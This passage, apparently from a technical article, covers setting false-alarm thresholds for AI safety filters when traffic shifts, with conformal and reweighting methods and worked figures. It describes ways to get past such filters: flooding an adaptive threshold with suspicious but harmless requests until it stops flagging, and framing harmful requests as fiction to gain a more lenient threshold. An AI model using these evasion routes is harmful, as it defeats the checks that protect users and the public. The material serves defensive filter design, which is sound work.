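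Gao therefore counts each task only once, however many attempts it includes. Templates cause the same problem in chat traffic, where thousands of users may paste in the same prompt with a different name. But deleting the duplicates changes what is being measured. If one template makes up a fifth of all requests, it should get a fifth of the weight in the per-request FPR, even though it adds little evidence about the other requests.

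Prompts that appear in both samples also spoil the final test. In a dataset for predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of 969 test requests also appeared in the training set, including 52 that were in the calibration sample. Excluding all 207 lowered detection at the 5% setting from 71.9% to 70.7%. This effect was small, but it could be much larger for a filter that memorises its training examples.

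### Temperature and Platt scaling

Engineers can also use labelled examples to correct a filter's probabilities. Many classifiers compute a number z, called a logit, and convert it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling replaces z with z/T. The engineer chooses the temperature T that makes the probabilities best fit the labelled examples. With T = 2, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 82% instead of 95%.

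Temperature scaling doesn't change which requests a filter flags if its threshold is 50%, because a logit of 0 gives 50% at any temperature.

Platt scaling replaces z with az + b and fits a and b to the labelled examples. The constant b can correct for scores that are uniformly too high or too low, so a fixed probability threshold may then flag different requests. Both methods need harmful and harmless examples, whereas a false-alarm threshold needs only harmless ones.

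As long as a is positive, neither method changes the order of the scores. A threshold of t on the old logits flags the same requests as a threshold of a·t + b on the new ones. Rescaling therefore offers the same choice of false-alarm and detection rates as moving the threshold, and AUROC stays the same. In the invented example, a 1% FPR on stories means catching 9% of harmful requests, whatever the scale.

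A negative value of a reverses the order of the scores, which can improve detection of one family of attacks but make the average worse. For example, reversing HiddenDetect's scores would raise its AUROC on one family of attacks against Llama 3 from 0.09 to 0.91, but would lower its average over twelve families from 0.59 to 0.41, which is worse than chance.

Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence when the confidence score depends on more than two options. Suppose a model gives the four options in one question probabilities of 50%, 48%, 1% and 1%. In a second question, it gives one option 45% and the other three about 18% each. The model seems more confident about the first question, but with T = 0.5 the top probabilities become 52% and 67%, so the second question ranks higher. The chosen answers stay the same, but the system may abstain on different questions.

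Even perfect probabilities would not give every task the same FPR. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the engineer fits the probabilities separately for each task in the invented example. She then flags every request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. By Bayes' rule, this flags 1.2% of harmless requests in mathematics and 0.25% in creative writing. It catches 77% of harmful requests in mathematics but only 3.5% in creative writing. An operator who has to keep the FPR below a fixed limit therefore still needs to calculate a quantile of the harmless scores for each task.

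### Adjusting the threshold after every case

If tasks keep changing, a single reset soon becomes outdated. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed updating the threshold continuously. They designed the method for prediction ranges, such as a range for tomorrow's stock-market volatility, but it also works for controlling the false-alarm rate.

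The filter keeps a working rate, α(t), and puts its threshold at the score that this share of the calibration scores exceed. After each harmless case, it updates the rate:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t))

Here α is the budget, error(t) is 1 if the case set off a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size, which sets how fast the threshold moves. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a false alarm lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which raises the threshold. A case without a false alarm raises the rate by 0.0005. Nineteen such cases therefore offset one false alarm, which matches a 5% budget of one false alarm in every 20 cases.

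The long-run FPR approaches the budget whatever the traffic does. Once the working rate falls below 0, the filter flags nothing, so the next update has to raise it. Once it is above 1, the filter flags everything, so the next update has to lower it. The rate can therefore never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up all the updates over T cases gives

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × (αT − number of false alarms)

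The left side stays bounded, so the average false positive rate (FPR) must approach the budget α as T grows. If the working rate starts at 5% and γ = 0.01, the average FPR is within 96/T of α. It therefore takes 9,600 harmless cases to guarantee that the average is within one percentage point of α.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, aiming to cover the true volatility 90% of the time. They show results for four of the twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed setting clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed setting missed the target by a wide margin during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to 90%. They report that the adaptive method also worked well on the other eight stocks.

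The guarantee covers only the average FPR, so it still allows a safety filter to behave badly. A filter that flagged every request 5% of the time and none the rest of the time would also have an average FPR of 5%. With γ = 0.01, six false alarms in a row push the working rate from 5% to below 0. The filter then lets everything through, including attacks, until 14 clean cases have brought the rate back to 0. An attacker could exploit this by sending harmless requests that look suspicious.

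The invented example has this problem even without an attacker. If stories replace mathematics but the calibration scores still come from mathematics, a 5% FPR on stories requires a working rate of about 0.4%. A single false alarm would lower the rate by more than twice that much, often switching the filter off for a while. A smaller γ makes this less likely but slows the response to a shift.

Replacing old calibration scores with recent ones can help keep the working rate near 5%. The same researchers' follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), does this in many of its experiments. It also acknowledges that such updates conflict with assumptions behind much of the earlier theory, although the long-run guarantee did not need those assumptions.

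Several later methods are designed to avoid a fixed step size. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four of them, including AgACI, which combines versions with different step sizes, and DtACI, which tunes the step size as it runs. The paper's own method also revises past predictions when new data arrive. That revision matters less for a safety filter that nobody retrains, because the scores of its old cases don't change.

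The basic method also assumes that each label arrives before the next case, but human reviews may take days. Suppose the filter starts with a 5% threshold for mathematics, which flags 26% of harmless stories, and the labels for the first 100 stories all arrive at once. The 100 updates lower the working rate from 5% to about −16%, and the filter flags nothing for the next 320 harmless cases. If the operator instead counts unflagged requests immediately and flagged ones only after review, the threshold drifts down while reviews are pending, and false alarms increase. An operator with slow reviews needs a much smaller γ, or limits on how far the working rate can move.

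Fast labels don't help with another limitation, which is that the guarantee covers only the average over all traffic. If creative writing makes up 5% of harmless requests, the filter can flag 40% of harmless stories and still meet its 5% budget, as long as the FPR on mathematics stays near 3.2%:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 3.2% = 5%

The update formula has no term for the task, so it would leave the writers' false alarms at 40% indefinitely. Keeping a separate working rate for stories would prevent this, but each rate would then be updated only with labels from its own task.

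## Resetting the threshold without new labels

Labelling examples of a new task takes time, but unlabelled requests are available as soon as people start using the system for it. An engineer can combine these requests with the old labelled examples to reset a threshold, but she has to assume something about how the traffic has changed. One method assumes covariate shift and reweights the old examples, while another assumes label shift and estimates how common harm has become. Either method can set a badly wrong threshold if its assumption is false, and she often can't tell from the unlabelled requests whether it is.

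### Giving old examples new weights

Suppose the calibration set for the invented filter contains 900 harmless mathematics questions and 100 harmless stories. A threshold of 2.59 gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on this mix. If stories grow to half of the traffic, the filter flags 3.1% of harmless requests at the same threshold.

Nobody has labelled the new requests, but the old labelled set contains both stories and mathematics questions. Importance weighting makes the old set resemble the new traffic by weighting each old case by its density ratio. Stories rose from 10% to 50% of requests, so each old story counts as 5 cases. Mathematics fell from 90% to 50%, so each old mathematics question counts as 0.56 of a case.

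The new threshold is the weighted 99% quantile, which is the score that cases with 1% of the total weight exceed. Here it is about 3.08, which brings the overall FPR back to 1%. (This is still an average, with an FPR of 1.9% on stories and 0.1% on mathematics.)

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a rule with a guarantee for small samples. Let w(x) be the density ratio of an input x. When a new input x arrives, each old case i receives the share

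w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The remaining share, whose numerator is w(x), goes to a hypothetical case with an infinite score. The threshold is the (1−α) quantile of this weighted distribution. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule, which counts the new case as a false alarm in advance.

Suppose the new case is shuffled in with the 1,000 old ones. Without a shift, every case is equally likely to be the new one. After this shift, any given story is nine times as likely to be the new one as any given mathematics question, because its weight is nine times as large. The weighted quantile works because it takes these unequal chances into account.

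The threshold now depends on the new input. The old weights add up to 1,000, so a 1% budget allows a total weight of about 10 above the threshold. A new story uses 5 of this, leaving room for one old story or nine old mathematics questions, while a new mathematics question uses only 0.56.

The guarantee holds only under covariate shift. The old data must also cover the new inputs, because reweighting a set of 1,000 mathematics questions cannot make it represent stories. And the engineer has to know the density ratio or estimate it accurately.

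### Estimating the weights

An engineer can estimate the density ratio with a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones, like the one operators can use to detect a shift. If the classifier gives an old input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is p/(1−p). For example, an old input with an estimated probability of 80% gets a weight of 4.

The weights only have to be right up to a constant factor, because any constant cancels in the rule. Under covariate shift, the density ratio among harmless requests is a constant times the ratio among all requests. An engineer can therefore estimate the weights by comparing all the old traffic with all the new traffic, then use them on harmless examples.

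Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They predicted a range for each noise level and simulated a shift in the inputs. The target coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, was 90%. Average coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

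This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the test was easy. Each measurement had only five input variables, and the simulated shift had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumed. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of being new, which would have made the case's weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 99%.

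### Effective sample size

Unequal weights also make a calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

If every weight is the same, the effective sample size equals the number of cases. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 mathematics examples, and 10 of them are word problems that resemble the new traffic. Those 10 have a weight of 50 each, and the other 990 have a weight of 0.1 each. The weights add up to 500 + 99 = 599, and their squares add up to 25,000 + 9.9 = 25,009.9. The effective sample size is 599² / 25,009.9, or about 14.

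The ten word problems hold 83% of the total weight, so they almost entirely determine the threshold. Fourteen examples are too few to support a 5% budget, even under the rule that controls only the average. If a new request also has a weight of 50, the imaginary case receives 50/649 of the total, or 7.7%. This exceeds the 5% budget, so the threshold is infinite and the filter can't flag the request.

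In the noise experiment, coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without them. Tibshirani and colleagues then ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size. Coverage varied by almost the same amount as with weights, so the effective sample size formula gave a good estimate of the lost precision.

### Weighting prompts by their meaning

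Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapted weighting to prompts. The paper first appeared in October 2025. Their method, DS-CP, needs labelled questions from an old subject and a batch of unlabelled questions from a new one:

1. Turn all the questions into embeddings, which are similar for questions with similar meanings.
2. Train a classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones, and convert its probabilities into weights.
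3. Give the imaginary case with an infinite score the same weight as the heaviest old case.
4. Use the weighted quantile as the threshold for the whole batch.

Step 3 differs from the original rule, which would use the new question's own weight. After a large shift, that weight can be far larger than any of the old weights. The threshold then becomes infinite, as it did for the request with a weight of 50.

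Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on about 10,000 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU dataset. The questions covered 17 subjects and had six options each. For each question, the method produces a set of answers that should include the correct one 90% of the time. An answer's score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to it, and the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. The team calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects, using 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

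With the ordinary conformal method, every model had some pairs of subjects with coverage well below 90%. For several models, the median was also below 90%, so a threshold set on one subject failed on the other in more than half of the pairs. DS-CP raised the median for every model and made very low coverage rarer, but the answer sets became somewhat larger.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the weights, because DS-CP is also more cautious: the imaginary case takes up part of the error budget. Lin and colleagues prove that the amount it takes up is between 1/(m+1) and 1/(√m+1), where m is the effective sample size. When m is 14, that is between about 7% and 21%, compared with a total budget of 10%.

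They argue that DS-CP does more than enlarge every set, because coverage rose most for the pairs where the ordinary method had failed worst. But raising every threshold by the same amount might well produce a similar pattern, since a pair with 70% coverage has more room to improve than one with 95%. Comparing DS-CP with an ordinary threshold raised by a fixed amount would help settle this.

Moving from one exam subject to another is also a much smaller change than moving to creative writing. Law and chemistry questions in this test all have six options and one correct answer, so the score means the same thing for both subjects. A story has no answer key. Its embedding may resemble that of a chemistry question because both mention arsenic, but their scores may still differ. DS-CP's coverage guarantee weakens as the score distributions of the old and new questions move apart, and Lin and colleagues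 did not test it on open-ended writing.

### When every weight is the same

Leong tried weighting on the four safety classifiers from the detection experiments. After an alarm, the system compared the embeddings of 300 old texts with those of new ones and estimated weights, limited to between 0.1 and 10. It then produced a set of labels for each new text ("safe", "unsafe" or both) that should include the correct label 90% of the time. The table gives approximate coverage when the new texts were paraphrases of harmful prompts.

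| Classifier | Before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% | 300 |

Weighting helped DeBERTa a lot but did almost nothing for the other three. Their old and new embeddings were so easy to separate that every old text's estimated chance of being new was close to zero. Every weight therefore fell to the minimum of 0.1, and equal weights have the same effect as no weighting. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which an engineer could easily mistake for a sign of success.

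Part of the problem was that Text-Moderation's embeddings have 768 dimensions. A linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even random ones. Leong checked this by randomly splitting 500 of Text-Moderation's old texts into "old" and "new". The classifier got 94% of its training examples right but did little better than chance on texts it had not seen (AUROC 0.53). About 30% of the weights fell to the minimum although the distribution had not changed.

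Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. On published jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The 69.0% appears to be ShieldGemma's coverage without weights. The collapsed weights had already reached about 76.5%, so fixing them added about 13 points rather than 20.5.

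That small advantage for the collapsed weights probably has little to do with the new texts. Leong's system gave the imaginary case a weight of 1, ten times that of each old text, which made the threshold more cautious.

Using 32 dimensions may not be safe for other classifiers. With 64, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again but Llama Guard's did not, and with 128 both collapsed. Llama Guard's 88.5% also rests on an effective sample size of about 20. Leong measured the gain in coverage only on jailbreaks, not on the paraphrases, where coverage had fallen much further.

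The experiment also broke the assumption behind the method, because all the old texts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Even perfect weights would therefore provide no guarantee. Leong also did not measure how often the sets contained both labels, which matters because a system that always answers "safe or unsafe" has 100% coverage but is useless.

An engineer who tries weighting should look at the weights as well as the effective sample size, and test the old-versus-new classifier on texts it was not trained on. If the classifier still separates old texts from new ones almost perfectly, the old set probably has too few texts that resemble the new traffic.

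### Estimating how common harm has become

Label shift doesn't change the false positive rate, so an operator who only needs to keep that rate under a limit can keep the same threshold. The threshold does need to be reset if the operator wants a certain share of flags to be correct, which first requires knowing how common harm has become.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new shares from a classifier's confusion matrix. This is a table of how often the classifier gives each verdict to each class, measured on the old labelled data. On mathematics, the invented filter has this one:

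| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75% | 1% |
| Not flagged | 25% | 99% |

If π is the new share of harmful requests, the filter should flag this share of the traffic:

share flagged = 0.75π + 0.01(1−π)

Suppose it flags 4.7% of new requests. Solving the equation gives

π = (0.047 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01) = 5%

The share of harmful requests has therefore risen from one in 1,000 to one in 20, and calculating this required no new labels. With more than two classes, the same calculation becomes a set of linear equations.

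Suppose the operator wants half of all flags to be correct. When one request in 1,000 was harmful, that target required a threshold of 3.39, which caught only 35% of harmful requests. At the new share, a threshold of 1.67 is enough, and it catches 91%. The FPR rises to 4.7%, so the lower threshold helps only an operator who can tolerate that many false alarms.

The new shares also correct the filter's probabilities. Each class's weight is its new share divided by its old one, which is 50 for harmful requests and 0.95 for harmless ones. A request that used to have a 2% chance of being harmful now has about a 52% chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same method for both kinds of shift, with weights that depend on the input for covariate shift and on the label for label shift.

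This can work even with an inaccurate or poorly calibrated filter, but every class in the new traffic must also appear in the old data, and the filter must flag harmful requests at a different rate from harmless ones. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. If they are close, it magnifies small errors. An error of one percentage point in the share flagged shifts π by 1.4 points for the mathematics filter, but by 3.6 points for a filter that flags 37% of harmful requests and 9.2% of harmless ones.

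A bigger danger is using the method on the wrong kind of shift. If stories replace mathematics questions and still only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the filter flags about 9.3% of the traffic. The formula relies on harmless requests still looking like mathematics questions, so it estimates that 11% of requests are harmful, which is more than a hundred times too high. An operator who trusted this estimate would lower the threshold and flag even more harmless stories.

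### A limit on the damage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a more modest approach. The engineer chooses fixed weights between 0 and 1 in advance, based on which old cases she trusts most, and doesn't estimate a density ratio. The method no longer promises to meet the budget exactly. Instead, it limits how far the FPR can exceed it:

excess ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

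Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole list of scores changes if old case i and the new case swap places. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the two cases' score distributions.

The new bound allows little excess when shifts are small. With 99 equally weighted cases, each at a distance of 0.01, the excess is at most two percentage points, so a 5% FPR budget becomes at most 7%. In the same situation, the general bound for conformal risk control allowed an FPR above 100%. The new bound is tighter because it averages the distances instead of summing them. It also depends only on the scores, so changes in wording don't affect it unless they change the scores.

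The bound is still of little use for large shifts. In the invented example, the distance between the scores of harmless mathematics questions and harmless stories is 0.38. The bound therefore guarantees only that a 1% threshold from mathematics has an FPR of at most about 63% on stories, where the true figure is 9.2%. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is meaningless when the bound is very large.

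Weighting the calibration examples can lower the bound, but it can leave less data for setting the threshold. Suppose the new traffic is all stories and the calibration set again has 900 mathematics questions and 100 stories. With equal weights, the excess could be as high as 56 points. If the mathematics questions get no weight, the bound falls to zero, but only 100 examples remain. If every calibration example gets no weight, the bound is also zero, because the threshold is infinite and the filter never flags anything.

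Fixed weights keep the original guarantee if nothing has changed. Barber and colleagues point out that the weights of Tibshirani and colleagues, which depend on the data, do not keep it in that case.

### Tasks with nothing in common

All of these methods need some link between the old task and the new one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied which links a learner needs when it has labels only from the old setting. The assumptions they considered include a small distance between the old and new inputs and the existence of a single classifier that does well on both.

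An error bound that Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, attributes to related work by Ben-David and others shows where each assumption comes in. The error on the new task is at most the sum of

- the lowest error that any available classifier achieves on the old task,
- a term that shrinks as the old sample grows,
- the average difference between the old and new labels for the same input, and
- the total variation distance between the old and new inputs.

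If the tasks share no inputs, the last term alone is 100%. Unlabelled data can help an engineer estimate that distance, but they contain no information about changed labels.

A simple argument shows that any method without new labels will fail in some cases, which a large bound alone doesn't prove. Suppose a filter has labelled examples from mathematics only, and a tenth of the new stories contain a graphic killing. These stories get the highest scores. One site allows them and another bans them. Both sites have the same labelled mathematics questions and unlabelled stories, so any method without new labels has to choose the same threshold for both, and that threshold will be wrong for at least one of them.

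If the threshold flags 1% of stories, the first site has an FPR of 1%, but the second catches only a tenth of the stories it bans. If it flags 10%, the second site catches them all, but the first has an FPR of 10%. No threshold suits both sites. The same argument covers a single site that changes its rule. (A method can always keep a false-alarm budget by never flagging anything, so the impossible part is keeping the budget while also catching harm.)

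Even when a link exists, a method may need an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. This matters here because the number of possible prompts is enormous. They also describe settings in which most of the sample can be unlabelled data from the new task, which is much easier to collect than labelled data.

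An operator with a false-alarm budget can avoid the need for overlap by setting the threshold on the new stories as if all of them were harmless, but this works only if harm is rare. At the site that bans graphic killings, a tenth of the stories are harmful, so the filter would miss most of the harmful ones. To find out whether harm is rare, someone has to read and label some of the stories.

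## Separate thresholds for each task type, and inputs that fit none

An engineer who has labelled harmless examples from several task types can compute a separate threshold for each type instead of pooling the examples. This is called group-conditional calibration. The system then identifies the task type of each new request and applies the matching threshold. In the invented example of a filter for harmful requests, the thresholds are 2.33 for mathematics and 3.33 for stories, and the filter flags 1% of harmless requests of each type.

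If separate thresholds give every task type a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the overall FPR is 1% for any mix of types, because it is a weighted average of the rates for each type. By contrast, the single threshold of 2.47 that gave a 1% FPR when stories made up 5% of harmless requests would give 3.9% if they made up half. Separate thresholds don't help with changes within a type, though, such as a switch from limericks to war novels.

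### The cost of ten thresholds

A threshold for a 5% FPR with 95% confidence needs at least 59 harmless examples. If the engineer sets ten thresholds this way, each has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its budget, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, she can divide the 5% chance of failure equally among them, which leaves 0.5% for each. This is called a Bonferroni correction. The minimum for each type is then

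log 0.005 / log 0.95 = 103.3

so she needs 104 harmless examples of each type, or 1,040 in total.

The minimum number of examples per type grows slowly with the number of types, and even with a hundred types it is only 149. Finding the examples can be much harder. If a type makes up one in 1,000 harmless requests, reviewers who sample at random have to read about 104,000 of them to find 104. It is much faster to sort the traffic by type first and have reviewers read only requests of that type.

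The correction also reduces detection. With 104 harmless stories and none allowed above the threshold, the typical FPR is 0.7% and the filter catches about 7% of harmful creative-writing requests, compared with 10% for a single threshold set on 59 stories. With 1,000 stories the loss is much smaller, because the correction lowers the number allowed above the threshold only from 38 to 32.

A separate threshold can be worse than a shared one when labels are very scarce. In the dataset-to-dataset test by Salem and colleagues, Llama answered 28% of ARC questions with a threshold set on 50 labelled ARC questions, and 34% when those 50 were pooled with questions from MMLU-Pro. With 100 labelled questions, it answered 56% with the separate threshold and 36% with the shared one.

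### A tree of groups

Some task types will always have too few examples. Salem and colleagues' main method handles this by arranging the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty within each subject at the bottom. The method is for systems that abstain, and the limit is again 10% wrong answers among those given. It works as follows:

1. Start with the most specific groups. For each, find the most permissive threshold that keeps wrong answers within the limit at the required confidence. If there is none, the group gets no threshold.
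2. Set aside the calibration questions that these groups would answer, and use the rest to set the threshold for the broader group above them.
3. Continue up to the top of the tree.
4. For a new question, try the thresholds in the same order, from the most specific group to the broadest. Answer if the question's uncertainty score is within one of them, and abstain if it is within none.

Step 2 sets the global threshold using only the questions left unanswered after the group thresholds are applied, which makes it much stricter. Otherwise, a hard question that fails the strict threshold for hard questions might still pass a global threshold calibrated on a mixture with many easy ones.

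The tree divides the 5% chance of failure among all its groups. With five groups, each gets 1%, so a group needs at least 44 answered calibration questions with no errors, compared with 29 for a single threshold. Salem and colleagues admit any group with at least 30 examples, so a five-group tree can include groups of 30 to 43 examples that can never get a threshold.

When a small group uses a broader group's threshold, the guarantee holds only on average across the broader group. Suppose the invented filter has too few labelled examples of crime fiction and uses its threshold for stories instead. If harmless crime fiction scores one point higher than other stories, the filter flags 9.2% of it, the same rate at which it flagged ordinary stories under the mathematics threshold.

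### A harder mix of questions

To show why groups matter, Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions. They then tested it on a mix that was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. The table gives the share of trials in which more than 10% of the answers were wrong. Ideally, this would be at most 5%.

| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds | One threshold, difficulty from another model | Separate thresholds, difficulty from another model |
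|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

In the first two columns of results, a hard question is one with a high uncertainty score, so a shift towards hard questions is automatically a shift towards high scores. The last two columns avoid this circularity by measuring difficulty with a different model's scores, and the single threshold still failed often.

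Qwen's average error rate across all these trials was 9.9%, just inside the limit, so many of the failures behind the 47% figure must have been small. With a single threshold, the error rate also exceeded the limit in 11% of trials when the mix had not changed.

Separate thresholds without a tree fixed the problem for Qwen and Llama. Salem and colleagues tested the tree in another experiment, in which the mix did not change. Neither model exceeded the limit in 500 trials on ARC. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, but this bound applies only to new splits of the same 1,172 questions.

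Participation fell by 37 percentage points for Qwen (from 84.9% to 47.8%) and by 22 points for Llama (from 69.5% to 47.5%). The Bonferroni correction accounted for about 11 of Qwen's 37 points, and Salem and colleagues attribute the rest to the stricter thresholds that result from step 2.

Most of the safety gain came from answering fewer questions. With the ordinary single threshold, the error rate in the worst-affected difficulty group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials. When Salem and colleagues made the single threshold strict enough to match the share of questions answered with the tree, it protected that group about as well. The one clear exception was Gemma on the harder mix, where the group exceeded the limit in 8.6% of trials with the stricter single threshold and 5.4% with the tree. The tree's advantage is that it automatically finds a safe share of questions to answer, whereas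 the stricter threshold was set using the tree's share.

These experiments don't test thresholds for different task types, because ARC contains only science questions and the groups were levels of difficulty. MMLU-Pro does have separate subjects, but at the 10% limit the models answered almost none of its questions. The experiments are good evidence that a changed mix of questions can make a single threshold fail and that separate thresholds can fix the problem, but they provide little evidence about how well a tree of subjects would work.

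Salem and colleagues point out that even under equal error limits, a group with more errors will get fewer answers, so they advise operators to track each group's participation as well as its errors.

### Requests sorted into the wrong group

Separate thresholds depend on the system that sorts the requests. Suppose it mistakes 10% of harmless stories for mathematics. The filter flags 9.2% of those and 1% of the others, so the FPR on stories is

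0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9.2% = 1.8%

This assumes that the sorting errors are unrelated to the filter's scores. In the worst case, the misplaced tenth includes every story that scores above the mathematics threshold, and the FPR returns to 9.2%.

The opposite mistake reduces detection. If the system treats harmful mathematics requests as stories, the filter catches 37% of them instead of 75%. An operator who watches only false alarms won't notice, because the false positive rate on mathematics questions misclassified this way drops to 0.04%.

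The engineer can instead set the mathematics threshold using everything the sorter labels mathematics, including its mistakes. This keeps the group's FPR at 1% as long as the sorter keeps making the same mistakes, but it barely helps the stories mislabelled as mathematics. If stories are 5% of harmless traffic, the mislabelled ones make up only about 0.5% of the mathematics group, so they barely change its threshold, and the filter still flags about 9% of them.

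Someone has to check a sample of the sorter's decisions by hand to find out how it handles real stories. This check needs repeating because the sorter is also a classifier and can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Stories that contain code

A request may belong to two types at once, such as a request for a thriller in which a character writes a computer program. If the engineer applies the higher of the two thresholds, anyone can get the more lenient threshold by adding a paragraph of fiction. If she applies the lower one, the filter flags more harmless stories.

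She could also split the request in two and check each part against its own threshold, giving each check half the error budget. But a request that is harmful only when its parts are combined might pass both checks.

Giving every combination of task types its own threshold works for two types but not for many. Ten types have 1,023 possible combinations, most of which will have almost no labelled examples.

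Multicalibration is an alternative designed for overlapping groups. In its usual form, it requires the filter's probabilities to match observed frequencies at every probability level within each group on a list, not just across all traffic.

To calibrate the filter across groups, the engineer looks for a group and a probability level at which the filter's probabilities are off by more than a small tolerance. She shifts those probabilities by the size of the error, then looks again. If she ignores very small groups, every correction lowers the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

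Accurate probabilities don't produce equal false-positive rates (FPRs), so an operator with an FPR budget needs a version that corrects thresholds instead of probabilities. Suppose scores for harmless code follow N(0.5,1) in the invented example. A fifth of harmless requests with code also contain a story, a fifth of those with a story also contain code, and these mixed requests score like other stories. The engineer starts with a threshold of 2.33 for every request, then adds one correction to it if the request contains a story and another if it contains code, so mixed requests get both. She adjusts the two corrections in turn until each group has an FPR of 1%.

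| Harmless request | Threshold | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 3.27 | 1.17% |
| Code only | 2.77 | 1.17% |
| Story and code | 3.71 | 0.34% |
| All requests with a story | – | 1% |
| All requests with code | – | 1% |

Both groups on her list meet the budget exactly, but the mixed requests don't, because "story and code" was not on the list. If she wants 1% for those requests too, she has to add them as a third group and find enough examples. With ten types, she needs only ten conditions, plus one for each combination she cares about. Repeatedly correcting the thresholds on the same examples can overfit them to those examples, so she should check the final thresholds on new ones.

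### Users who choose the framing

A user who wants to get past the filter can choose the task type. Giving stories their own threshold spares honest writers from false alarms, but it also makes it easier to get a harmful request through by framing it as a story. In the invented example, the filter catches a harmful request 75% of the time in a mathematics session. If the same request is framed as a story, the filter catches it 37% of the time when both types share the mathematics threshold, and only 9% of the time when stories have their own.

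This is a serious objection to letting the wording of a request determine its threshold. A partial answer is to sort requests by something the user can't easily change, as Anthropic does for biology. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, listed alongside the announcement *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), gives life-science professionals access to models with more permissive safeguards for biology-related work.

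An operator can also make a filter stricter for some users. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety*, the company may temporarily increase the sensitivity of its detection models for people who repeatedly break its rules, and undo this after a period with few or no violations.

Sorting by user is reliable only if the users are vetted well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes about 50,000 people who could use models without the usual blocking. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors screened inadequately. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so Anthropic could find suspicious conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. An operator who relaxes a threshold for one group should at least keep recording what the old threshold would have flagged.

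When a request framed as a story scores in the disputed range, the system could also send it to a more capable classifier instead of accepting it because it looks like fiction. In the invented example, about 8% of harmless stories and 28% of harmful ones fall in this range, between 2.33 and 3.33.

### Inputs that fit no group

A classifier that must choose among ten task types will assign one to every request, even a play in a language absent from its training data, so it needs a "none of these" option. One rule is to measure how far the request's embedding is from each type's examples, and to choose "none" if, for every type, that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the type's own examples.

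Feng and colleagues' distance measure, described earlier, shows why such a rule shouldn't block requests by itself. It flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. The flags were correct as a sign that the calibration set contained nothing similar, but using them to block requests would have stopped nearly all of those harmless conversations.

When an input fits none of the task types, the system can abstain. This is the simplest choice, and it limits wrong answers or missed attacks, but it also refuses every harmless request that is unfamiliar. For a new language or a new kind of creative work, the effective false positive rate is close to 100%.

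It can also pass the request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 does this for biology. When the classifier fires, the request goes to a model that can give less help to somebody planning a weapon. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports results from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, but passing 17.6% of them was clearly more useful than refusing them all.

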